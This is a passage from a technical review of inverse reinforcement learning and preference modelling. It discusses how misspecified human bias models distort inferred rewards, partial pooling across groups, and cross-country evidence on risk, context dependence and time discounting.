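Both IRL studies fixed the planner in advance. Nouri and colleagues had their policies maximise the reward, and Oliveira and colleagues assumed Boltzmann rationality with the same constants for both groups. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to appear as a difference in reward.

The sharing gap could have other causes. White players may have overlooked the call for help more often, or overestimated how much time sharing would take. These would be differences in attention or judgement, but this method would still have represented them as 0.27 and 0.08. A machine acting for a player should point out the call if the player overlooked it, but keep cooking if the player did not care about the other cook. In the Ultimatum Game, a high offer may come from generosity or from an exaggerated fear of refusal. Haim and colleagues avoid this problem because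 they only predict behaviour, but their models do not show what players want.

None of the three studies learned a bias for a particular population, and very little work from 2025 and 2026 does. Most recent methods for training language models on diverse feedback let the reward vary but keep the choice model the same. For example, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) gives each group its own reward weights on a shared set of features, then applies the usual Boltzmann formula to everyone. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, earlier work on varying rationality adjusts it to the type of feedback or the annotator's expertise.

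The closest exception is the method of Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They assume one reward function for everyone but let the rationality parameter depend on the annotator's characteristics x, such as age and gender. The probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 0 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x)(r₁ − r₀))), with β(x) = ψ₀(x) + g₁ψ₁(x) + g₂ψ₂(x) + …

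The researcher chooses the functions ψ, and the data determine the constants g and the rewards. The algorithm alternates between improving the rewards with β held fixed and improving β with the rewards held fixed. The term ψ₀ must have no free constant, because choices alone determine only the product of β and the difference in reward. The method gives a confidence interval for each g, so a researcher can test whether age, for example, makes a difference.

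This approach has the opposite weakness to that of the two IRL studies. It can fit a rationality level for each group only by assuming that all groups want the same things. Suppose older annotators prefer formal answers and younger ones prefer casual answers. With a single reward function, the method can represent this disagreement only by giving one group a β near zero or negative, which treats that group's choices as random or perverse. It also models only the amount and direction of error, so it cannot represent a bias such as short-sightedness.

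### Partial pooling

An observer does not have to choose between one model for everyone and an entirely separate model for each group. Partial pooling is a compromise in which all groups have the same form of bias and the strengths come from a common distribution. The estimate for each group is then a weighted average:

estimate = w × (group's own average) + (1 − w) × (average over all groups)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

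Here n is the number of people observed in a group, σ is the standard deviation between individuals within a group, and τ is the standard deviation between the groups' true averages. The term σ²/n measures the error in a group's observed average that comes from sampling only n people. The weight w is the share of the variation in observed averages that reflects real differences between groups. If the groups don't differ, τ is zero and every group's estimate is the overall average. Otherwise, w approaches 1 as n grows, and each group's estimate approaches its own observed average.

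If σ = 1 and τ = 0.2, the weight w on a group's own average is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.02) = 0.67 with 50 people and 0.04/(0.04 + 0.1) = 0.29 with 10. For example, if loss aversion averages 1.8 over all groups and 2.4 among the people observed in one group, the estimate for that group is 2.2 with 50 people and 1.97 with 10.

The same formula gives the typical error of each approach, assuming that the observer knows σ, τ and the overall average:

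| People observed | Group's own average | One average for everyone | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

With 10 people, a separate model is less accurate than a universal one even though the groups differ. The two are equally accurate at 25 people, and partial pooling is more accurate than either at any size. These proportions are realistic for at least one case, since the difference between white and Latino players in the kitchen game corresponds to a τ of about 0.2 when σ is 1. In practice the observer must also estimate τ, which is difficult with only two or three groups.

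*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested the formula on real ratings, though for individuals rather than groups. The data came from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries had conversations with language models and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Some people use the whole scale and others only part of it, so for each of 1,394 people, Raj fitted a line that converts a shared reward model's output into that person's scores. Raj then shrank each line's slope and intercept towards the population average.

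| How the scores were predicted | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Partial pooling | 23.33 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.6% compared with one line for everyone. It beat the single line once a person had given five ratings, whereas a separate line for each person needed 20 ratings to match the single line. The method corrects for how people use the scale but not for what they prefer, because a line with a positive slope cannot change the order in which the reward model ranks the answers.

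### Objections to modelling groups

The most common objection to separate models is that some samples are too small, and partial pooling only partly solves this problem. It lowers the average error by pulling the estimates for small groups towards those for everyone else, so an unusual small group will look more typical than it is. In the example with 10 people, a group whose true average is 0.6 above the rest will on average appear only 0.17 above. Raj found that partial pooling made predictions worse for 28% of people and recommends checking its effect on minorities, who may have supplied the fewest ratings.

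Critics also object that a group model stereotypes people. If a machine assumes that a Latino user wants to share and a white user does not, it will often be wrong, because group membership explains only 4% of the variation in sharing. Oliveira and colleagues warn that a machine that learns from a culture may also learn its prejudices, and they suggest filters on what the machine learns and does. In a University of Washington statement (2025), co-author Rajesh Rao nevertheless suggests that companies could train a model on a culture's values before releasing it in that culture. Supporters can reply that a universal model also stereotypes people, by treating everyone as a member of whichever group supplied most of the data. They can also use the group average only as a starting point and let each person's own choices override it.

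It is also unclear who belongs to which group. The American students in the study by Haim and colleagues were 44.5% Caucasian, 21% African American and 16% Asian American, so "American" behaviour was an average over several populations. Most people also belong to many groups at once, by age, religion, class and region. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, avoid labels by grouping annotators with similar preferences and training a reward model for each cluster. On a set of Reddit summaries, people's preferred answers won more often with this method. But clustering puts together annotators who choose alike, whether they do so because they want the same thing or because they make the same mistakes.

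The most radical reply is to drop groups and model each person. Two analyses of language-model ratings support this. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency predicted how people used the rating scale. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in people's starting levels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that neither demographics nor psychological traits usefully predicted how often annotators were inconsistent, either in PRISM or in a set of ratings of harmful content. Inconsistency depended largely on the combination of person and topic. Both results concern rating habits, so they do not rule out larger group differences in traits such as patience or attitudes to risk.

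Individual models can work with little data from each person if they share most of their structure. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), each person's reward function is a weighted mix of a few basic reward functions learned from everyone. For a new person, the method then has to estimate only a handful of weights, which it can do from a few comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly treats each person's reward weights as a draw from a population and infers them from a few examples. Both methods keep the Boltzmann formula, so they too attribute every difference between people to a difference in preference.

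Knowing a person's group helps when the observer knows nothing else about them, but the benefit may be small. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.2, it reduces the typical error of a guess about that person by only about 2%. The group average matters more when a machine makes one decision for many people, such as setting a country's default savings rate, because individual differences then largely cancel out while an error in the group average affects everyone.

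## How much error a wrong bias model causes

If small errors in the bias model do little harm, one model for everyone is good enough, and separate models for each population are not worth the extra data.

If a person multiplies value by 0.80 for each year of waiting and is indifferent between paying 50 now for a benefit that arrives in five years and going without it, the benefit must be worth 50/0.80⁵ = 152.6 to them on arrival. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.95 would infer 50/0.95⁵ = 64.6, which is 58% too low. A machine that could deliver the benefit today at a cost of 100 should do so, but it would not if it used the analyst's figure.

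The table shows how far the analyst's estimate falls below the true value of 152.6 for other assumptions and delays, when the true factor is 0.80:

| Factor the analyst assumes | Benefit in 1 year | Benefit in 5 years | Benefit in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 2% too low | 12% too low | 39% too low |
| 0.85 | 6% too low | 26% too low | 70% too low |
| 0.95 | 16% too low | 58% too low | 97% too low |

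Here the error shrinks steadily as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, though even a small mistake matters over a long delay. Researchers disagree about whether error in IRL generally shrinks this steadily as the assumed bias model gets closer to the true one.

### When a wrong planner still gives the right reward

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the planner are harmless. Let g be the person's true planner, f the planner the observer assumes, and R the person's reward function. The observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce it under the assumed planner, so that f(R′) = g(R). The assumed planner f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

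- Whenever f(R′) = g(R), the reward functions R′ and R are equivalent.
- Whenever f(R′) = f(R), they are also equivalent, so the observer makes no serious error when the model is right.
- The assumed planner can produce every policy that the true planner can.
- The two planners are different, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. Under the weaker one, they must have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine cannot find the best policy and has to choose among worse ones. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data in both cases.

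| Planner the observer assumes | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | Any, if the person's most likely actions are exactly the best ones in every state and no action has zero probability | Only a wrong β |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong size of bonus |
| Optimal choice | None | None |

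Assuming Boltzmann rationality is much safer than assuming perfect choice. Suppose someone picks the best of three meals 40% of the time and each of the other two 30% of the time, however bad one of them is. An observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann choice will still identify the best meal.

However, systematic biases often violate the condition. For example, a daily smoker who wants to quit and a naive procrastinator both take the worse action most of the time.

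### Small errors in discounting and beliefs

The same paper has a stricter result for two other parts of the planner, the discount factor and the transition function. If the observer assumes the wrong one for either, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to give even the right optimal policies. The result for discounting requires that the planners respond in the same way to reward functions that differ only by potential-based shaping, as optimal and Boltzmann planners do, and that the person's actions affect what happens next in at least one state. The result for transitions requires that the planners ignore any reshuffling of reward among the possible next states that leaves its expected value unchanged.

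These results demand an exact match, and Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies. To test this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced equivalence with a distance between reward functions called STARC. To calculate it:

1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and by reshuffling among next states.
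2. Scale both results to length 1.
3. Halve the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between them.

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. An observer's planner is ε-robust if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one and the other three conditions still hold when "equivalent" is replaced by "within ε".

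For Boltzmann choice, they proved that the harmless mistakes are exactly those in which the person acts as a Boltzmann-rational person would with a reward function at most ε away from the true one. An error of any size in β is harmless. But under the same conditions as before, no error in the discount factor, however small, is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The same holds for an error in the transition function, even if it affects only one action in one state. In the worst case, then, the inferred reward function may be no better than an unrelated one.

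A tiny error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a true discount factor of 0.94 per day. From an evening out, Ana gains 940 now and loses 1,000 the next day, while Ben loses 940 now and gains 1,000 the next day. Since 0.94 × 1,000 = 940, both are indifferent and behave the same way, so an observer has to infer the same reward function for both. If the observer and the machine use a factor of 0.95, the next day counts for 950, which makes the evening worth −10 to Ana and +10 to Ben. Whatever the observer infers will be wrong for at least one of them. Multiplying the rewards by a thousand increases the gap between these two values from 20 to 20,000, so bringing the assumed factor closer to the true one does not help if the rewards can be large enough.

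Giving the machine the correct discount factor of 0.94 does not solve the problem, because an observer who assumes 0.95 cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by shaping at 0.95. The optimal actions for these reward functions can differ at 0.94.

Mistaken beliefs about the world cause similar trouble. For example, on a slippery floor, a step to the right might go straight or along either diagonal, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for every move to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so it also averages 1. Someone who believes the floor is slippery will act the same way under both. But on a firm floor, every step goes straight, so the first function rewards moving right and the second penalises it. An observer who misses the person's false belief about the floor interprets their behaviour with the wrong transition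 function, so this theorem also covers overconfidence and similar biases.

Even with a perfect bias model, a machine may not be able to infer enough about people's rewards to help them act without the bias. In an example from Skalse and Abate's paper on non-exponential discounting, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy a benefit (+30). With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. At the gym, however, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, while going home is worth 0. A naive person therefore buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. Without discounting, the plan is worth 13, so a helpful machine would encourage it.

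If the reward for buying rises by 15 and the rewards for both options at the gym fall by 30, a hyperbolic discounter behaves as before, because they halve the later loss of 30 and it cancels the gain of 15. Without discounting, the plan is now worth −2 and the machine should advise against it. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for every reward function, in any episodic environment where the person has some control over where they end up, unless the two ways of discounting give the same weight to the next step relative to the present. They leave open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong kind of discount function, such as an exponential one for a hyperbolic discounter.

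### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function by a few numbers θ and infer the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. They measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred θ.

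When actions are continuous, any recorded data could come from a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the observer's model, in every state and for every reward function, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameter θ is more than half of the largest possible. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, where a low θ means a preference for low numbers, and the recorded choice is 1. The person could have a low θ but also a bias toward a very narrow range of numbers that includes 1. Because the range is so narrow, the bias hardly changes the overall probabilities, but the observer sees the 1 and wrongly concludes that the person prefers high numbers.

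Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the data exactly. They prove that the error stays under control if the choice model is strongly log-concave. This means that for every state, every action and any two values θ and θ′,

log π(a|s;θ′) ≤ log π(a|s;θ) + ∇log π(a|s;θ)·(θ′ − θ) − (c/2)|θ′ − θ|²

for some constant c above 0. In other words, the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. The average squared error in θ is then at most 2D/c, where D is the divergence averaged over the states the person visits.

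With unlimited data, the observer's model at the true θ fits the behaviour worse than the person's real choice probabilities do, by exactly D. No model can fit better than the real probabilities, so moving to the best-fitting θ improves the fit by at most D. Because of the curvature, this improvement is also at least c/2 times the squared distance between the true θ and the best-fitting θ. The squared distance is therefore at most 2D/c.

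The error bound depends heavily on c. In a Boltzmann choice between soup and a sandwich with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing soup. Suppose D is 0.01, roughly the gap between a 73% and a 67% chance of soup. If the observer knows that the two meals differ in value by at most 1, then c is 0.20 and the error in that difference is at most about 0.32. If they could differ by as much as 4, then c falls to 0.018 and the error could exceed 1. The guarantee is weakest for people who rarely make mistakes, because the observer can learn little from their choices about how strongly they prefer the better option.

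Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases. If the true and assumed discount factors are γ and γ′, there are A actions, and rewards are at most M, then

D ≤ 2AM |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

The bound falls to zero as the factors approach each other, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 1 and factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it allows a divergence of 167, while the divergence from guessing at random would never exceed 1.6.

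Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward θ grows, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds.

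### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues therefore tested whether the reward error stays small in practice. They began with three 8-by-4 grids, each with a goal worth 3, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava that trapped the player. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer knew everything about the environment except the goal's value, which it chose from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The simulated players either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply, but the observer assumed Boltzmann choice with neither bias. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

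The next test used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer used 10,000 recorded moves to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad was in. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. Errors were again small when divergences were small.

To test this with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game and trained a network to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to compensate too little for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this human policy with a near-optimal one. The inferred position became more accurate as the share of the human policy increased, and small errors in the model never caused large errors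 in the reward.

This is the most direct evidence that inference improves gradually as the bias model improves, but the best model in the series was the policy fitted to these same players, so it was accurate by construction. A bias model taken from psychology, or from another population, could be wrong in ways that no mixture of human and optimal play would reproduce. Pooling ten players also hides any differences between them.

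### Why the two lines of work disagree

Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward function, so a single bad case breaks it. Hong and colleagues test a few ordinary reward functions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this difference and describe how to narrow it. If the true reward function belongs to a set of likely ones with 95% probability, the observer picks from that set whenever it can, and the planner is ε-robust on the set, then the inferred reward function is within ε of the true one with at least 95% probability.

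They also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate reject squared distance because it can be huge for two reward functions that differ only in scale, and tiny for two small reward functions with opposite signs. STARC avoids both problems, and a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret relative to what is at stake. But because STARC ignores scale, it doesn't distinguish a person who hardly cares from one who cares a great deal. Skalse and Abate prove, for example, that no planner whose policies vary continuously with the reward is robust to tiny changes in the observed policy, for any ε below 1. The simplest case is a person who is almost indifferent, so that a slight error in the observed policy reverses the inferred preference. Under STARC this is the largest possible error, although the person would lose very little from it.

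The most important difference is which reward functions each analysis allows. Ana's and Ben's rewards differ by shaping, which does not change behaviour. Choice probabilities therefore stay the same along that direction, so c would have to be zero and Hong and colleagues' bound would be infinite. Their condition thus excludes the cases behind Skalse and Abate's theorems on discounting and transitions. Hong and colleagues say that they set this ambiguity aside, and in their experiments the observer had only one number to infer.

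For the same reason, a small error in the bias model causes only a small error in the example at the start of the section. The analyst knows the price and infers a single benefit, so no large hidden rewards can cancel out. Skalse and Abate note that if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. Small errors are therefore likely to be tolerable in narrow tasks with few unknowns. Restricting everything a person wants in this way would require strong assumptions, and the true reward function might not satisfy them.

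A badly wrong bias model can do serious harm even in typical cases. Chan and colleagues warn that a wrong model can be worse than no inference, and they found that choosing the wrong model usually mattered far more than which bias the person had. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward without considering a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the two rewards are similar. An observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount and a fixed planning horizon, still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. In the simulations of Shah and colleagues, a wrong model did less harm, because a demonstrator with a mild bias usually still reached the best square.

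Together, these results give some support to a universal model with the right kind of bias at roughly the right strength, and much less to one that leaves out a bias.

### Why more data does not cure a wrong model

Studying a thousand people like the first one would only make the analyst in the opening example more confident in the estimate of 64.6. The analyst can discover the mistake only with a different kind of data, such as what the same person would pay for the same benefit arriving in one year. That payment is 122.1, from which the analyst would infer a value of 128.5. The two estimates conflict, so the analyst can tell that the assumed factor is wrong, provided the benefit is worth the same whenever it arrives. An analyst who lets the value depend on the date can explain both payments and won't detect the mistake.

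Steinhardt and Evans argue that fitting a model to behaviour can favour the wrong reward function. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a small error about how people plan may lower its accuracy below 99%. An observer who chooses the more accurate model will then conclude that the person enjoys boring tasks, and will wrongly expect them to carry on with the task when a short cut to the goal appears.

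The details of a person's behaviour might show whether they are working towards a goal or enjoy the task itself, since people do the task differently in each case. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists expected language models with grammatical trees to predict text better than models that treat it as a plain sequence of words, but the plain sequence models predicted it better. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions that depend most on the reward.

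Observing people in more situations may not help, because the impossibility theorem holds for any number of environments. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment were available.

The large datasets that companies hold are also often poorly suited to inferring long-term plans. They usually consist of short records of many people, whereas long-term plans show up only when an observer follows the same person for a long time. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls. If a candidate gains 2 points, an observer can't tell from the polls whether 2% of voters switched to them, or 6% switched to them and 4% switched away. Similarly, an observer with brief records of a whole population can't tell whether people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one.

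Recent work makes the same distinction between too little data and a wrong model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives error bounds for limited data, but only for people who choose in the assumed Boltzmann-like way. If they choose differently, the method still estimates a well-defined reward function, but it may not be theirs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner with an inaccurate model of the environment and splits the reward error into a sampling term and a term for the learner's mistaken beliefs. More comparisons reduce the sampling term, but the other term remains unless the model of the environment also improves.

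*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well. An observer who assumes only that their average loss, compared with the best fixed behaviour, eventually falls to zero cannot always recover their preferences, because they may reveal almost nothing about the options they avoid. If the observer instead assumes Boltzmann choice, the paper gives a bound on the largest error in the inferred reward, based on how often the person visits each state. But the bound depends on an assumption that a beginner can hardly satisfy, since perfect Boltzmann-rationality requires knowing the exact value of every action.

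### What would settle the question

The theorems show that a small error in the bias model can be disastrous, but in the simulations it often is not. To find out which is more typical of people, researchers would have to fit bias models to real people from several populations, apply each model to a different population, and measure the error in the inferred rewards.

The main obstacle is again that researchers can't directly observe a person's true reward function. Giving people a goal avoids much of this problem. Hong and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues both tested people on tasks with known goals, but neither team compared populations.

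A suitable experiment would give people in several countries the same goals, fit a bias model in each country, and use every model to infer the goals of people in every country. It would compare these models with a pooled model and a plain Boltzmann choice model. The tasks would need delays and risks that lead people to choose the wrong option, since a steering game mostly tests skill. The researchers would fit the models on some people, test them on others, and measure how much of the attainable reward a machine would earn by acting on the inferred goals. If a model from one country worked almost as well in the others, a universal model would be good enough for such tasks. If it did much worse than each country's own model, the extra data for separate models would be worth collecting.

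## Whether human biases differ between populations

Psychologists and economists have measured biases in dozens of countries. Their results bear on whether a bias appears everywhere, and whether it has the same strength and form everywhere. A bias could have the same form in two countries but differ in strength. For example, people in both might fear losses more than they value gains, but one group might do so twice as strongly. A universal bias model assumes the same form and strength in every population, while a model with parameters fitted to each population assumes only the same form.

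### Choices learned from experience

Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, tested 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, each of which paid points with a fixed but hidden probability. The symbols always came in the same pairs, two of each kind:

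| Kind of pair | Better symbol | Worse symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Large prizes | 75% chance of 10 points | 25% chance of 10 points |
| Small prizes | 75% chance of 1 point | 25% chance of 1 point |

After each choice, the screen showed how many points each of the two symbols had given. Once people had learned which symbol was better in each pair, the researchers rearranged the pairs and stopped showing the results. In the key new pair, the worse large-prize symbol, worth 2.5 points on average, appeared beside the better small-prize symbol, worth 0.75. People chose the more valuable symbol only 33% of the time. They seem to have remembered how each symbol compared with the other one in its original pair instead of what it was worth.

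This error, called context dependence, appeared in all 11 countries. In each, people chose the more valuable symbol less than half the time, and no two countries differed significantly.

The participants then faced the same choice as a lottery, with the prizes and probabilities written on the screen. About 60% of their choices were now correct, but the countries differed. Anlló and colleagues summarised each person's caution as a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a 10-point prize. The median factor was 0.28 in Chile and 0.62 in Israel. For a typical Chilean participant, 10 points therefore counted as 2.8, and a 25% chance of winning them as 0.7, which is less than a certain point. For a typical Israeli participant, the same gamble counted as 1.55, which is more. People's factors in the lotteries were almost unrelated to their equivalent factors in the learning task (correlation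 0.08).

The study gives much stronger evidence that context dependence is widespread than that it is equally strong everywhere. Anlló and colleagues calculated that 46 people per country would be enough to detect the error within a country, and they ended up with about 51. Individual scores on the critical choice varied by about 30 percentage points, so a comparison of two such samples will often miss a true gap of less than about 17 points, such as 25% correct choices in one country and 40% in another. A test of all the countries and new pairs together is more sensitive, and it gave a borderline result (p = 0.049). The researchers set this result aside because model comparisons, which penalise extra parameters, strongly favoured leaving country out of the model. They also recommend re-examining the near-significant effects with larger samples. An earlier version of the paper, *Outcome context-dependence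 is not WEIRD* (2023), called context dependence a "hardcoded" feature of human cognition, but the published abstract omits the word.

### Risks described in words and numbers

The lottery results fit a larger body of work on prospect theory. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the 20 questions with which Kahneman and Tversky introduced the theory in 1979, with updated amounts in local currency. They compared the answers to pairs of questions because each pair tests a prediction of the theory, such as the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a larger but risky one.

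When the researchers pooled the countries, 12 of 13 such comparisons matched the 1979 results, and ten matched in every country. The other three concerned the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. One held in 84% of countries, another in 63%, and the third in 16%. The results varied more between questions than between countries.

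These results are strong evidence that most of the pattern is widespread, but they do not show that it is equally strong everywhere. An effect counted as replicated if it was statistically significant and went in the original direction, whatever its size. Most effects were smaller than in 1979, and answers to every question varied between countries more than chance would explain. The sample was also fairly uniform, since 14 of the 19 countries were European and two thirds of the participants had been to university.

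Tan, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Risk Attitude in the DuLong Minority Ethnicity of China*, studied people much less like the usual samples. They offered simple lotteries to 37 villagers from an isolated society of about 4,000 people. The villagers took risks for unlikely gains and avoided risks of unlikely losses, as prospect theory predicts. The sample was too small to show much about how strong these tendencies were.

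#### Estimates of the constants

L'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All Over the Map*, measured strength directly. They had 2,939 students in 30 countries choose between gambles and sure amounts, and paid each student for one choice picked at random. They described the weight of a probability p by

w(p) = exp(−m(−ln p)^a)

The constant a measures sensitivity to probability, and people with a lower a treat likely and unlikely outcomes more alike. For gains, m measures pessimism, since people with a higher m give less weight to the chance of winning. When a and m are both 1, people weight outcomes by their actual probabilities. Over the whole sample, a was 0.60 and m was 0.91 for gains, so people treated a 10% chance of winning as 22% and a 90% chance as 79%.

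For gains, the value of a was below 0.9 in every country and mostly above 0.5. For losses, it was in the same range in most countries, but students in Guatemala took probabilities almost at face value, while students in Cambodia and Nigeria hardly distinguished between different probabilities. Pessimism about gains was highest in rich countries such as Germany, Australia and the United States, and lowest in poor ones such as Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Nigeria.

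Such differences are large enough to affect an inference. Suppose a is 0.6 for two people, but m is 1.05 for one, about the American figure, and 0.75 for the other, as in some of the poorest countries. An even chance of €20 is worth €8.60 to the first person and about €11 to the second, so only the second prefers it to a sure €10. An observer who used the American m for both would overestimate the second person's value for the prize by 27%.

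Loss aversion averaged 1.94 and was higher in poor countries. The estimates imply a value of about 1.6 in the United States and 2.1 in a country with a tenth of its income per head. But *Loss Aversion around the World*, by Xie, Hwang and Pantelous, inferred loss aversion from how pension funds in 31 mostly rich countries invest and found that it increases with wealth. These findings may not conflict, since fund managers may differ from students and a pattern among rich countries may not extend to poor ones. Still, an observer could not safely infer a country's loss aversion from its income. Estimates also vary with the type of study, and the pooled estimates listed by Healthcare Economist are lower for financial lotteries than for brand choices.

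*Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2017) provides the largest set of country estimates, covering 53 countries. Rieger and colleagues found significant differences between countries, which they call "to some extent robust" and relate to both economic and cultural factors. L'Haridon and Vieider criticise the survey for asking what people would pay for a chance of gain, but what they would have to receive to accept a chance of loss. This difference in wording can be mistaken for a difference in how people treat gains and losses. The survey also had too few kinds of question to estimate the full theory, so Rieger and colleagues had to describe probability weighting by a single constant, the same for gains and losses.

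The two teams also disagree about culture. L'Haridon and Vieider found that Hofstede's cultural scores, which Nouri and colleagues used to set their negotiators' weights, explained almost none of the differences in their data. Average national income, inequality and a few other facts about each country explained 43% to 70% of the variation between countries in most of their constants, but somewhat less of the variation in attitudes to likely and unlikely losses.

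#### Whether the form is the same

L'Haridon and Vieider could describe every country with one formula, which supports a shared form. But the formula needed two constants for probability weighting, with different values for gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman's formula has only one constant for gains, so it cannot represent people in one country as more pessimistic than those in another without also changing their sensitivity to probability. A form that is too rigid can look universal if researchers test it only on similar people.

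The form of a bias can also change with the task. *The description–experience gap* (Garcia, Cerrotti and Palminteri, 2021) reviews experiments in which people learn the odds by trying the options repeatedly. People usually overweight rare events when told the probabilities, but tend to underweight them when they learn from experience. They also do not seem to show loss aversion when they learn from experience.

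Much of the behaviour that IRL studies, such as driving or choosing a route, depends on experience. Someone told that a road floods on 1% of days may worry too much about it, while someone who has driven it for years may worry too little. A model that uses bias constants estimated from written lotteries would correct for the experienced driver's bias in the wrong direction, even if those constants came from the driver's own country.

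### Waiting for money in 61 countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, analysed 13,629 responses to questions about money now or later. American participants first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Depending on their answers, the later sum then rose as high as $750 or fell as low as $505. In other countries the researchers adjusted the amounts to local incomes. Further questions tested for five inconsistencies:

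- **Present bias.** People take $500 now over $550 in a year, but prefer $550 in two years to $500 in one.
- **Magnitude effect.** People become more patient when all the sums are larger.
- **Gain–loss asymmetry.** People discount future gains more than future payments.
- **Delay–speedup asymmetry.** People become more or less patient depending on whether the survey describes the difference as a bonus for waiting or a charge for early payment.
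- **Subadditivity.** People discount more over two separate years than over the same two years taken together.

All five biases appeared in every country, and 54% of participants showed at least one. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common, at 40.1%, and the magnitude effect appeared in 13.8%. Subadditivity ranged from 2.7% of participants in Lebanon to 20.7% in New Zealand. A universal model that assumed everyone had present bias would therefore attribute it to many people who did not show it in this survey, although a few questions can easily miss a mild bias.

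The researchers also gave each person an impatience score from 0 to 19. The overall average was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Scores were higher in countries with lower incomes, more inequality and, especially, very high inflation. A person's income relative to the national median did not predict their score.

Higher inflation was associated with more impatience but fewer inconsistencies of most kinds, including present bias. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that people in bad financial circumstances may be more consistent because they keep choosing the earlier money. This makes present bias hard to compare between countries. For example, someone with a strong present bias might halve the value of money for each year of delay and halve it again if it is not immediate. They would take $500 now over $750 in a year, because the later sum counts as $187.50.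 They would also take $500 in one year over $750 in two, because those count as $125 and $93.75. Since they never reverse their choice, a test with these amounts would record no present bias. A low rate of reversals can therefore mean either that people are consistent or that they are very impatient. Taking the money early may also be sensible when inflation is high.

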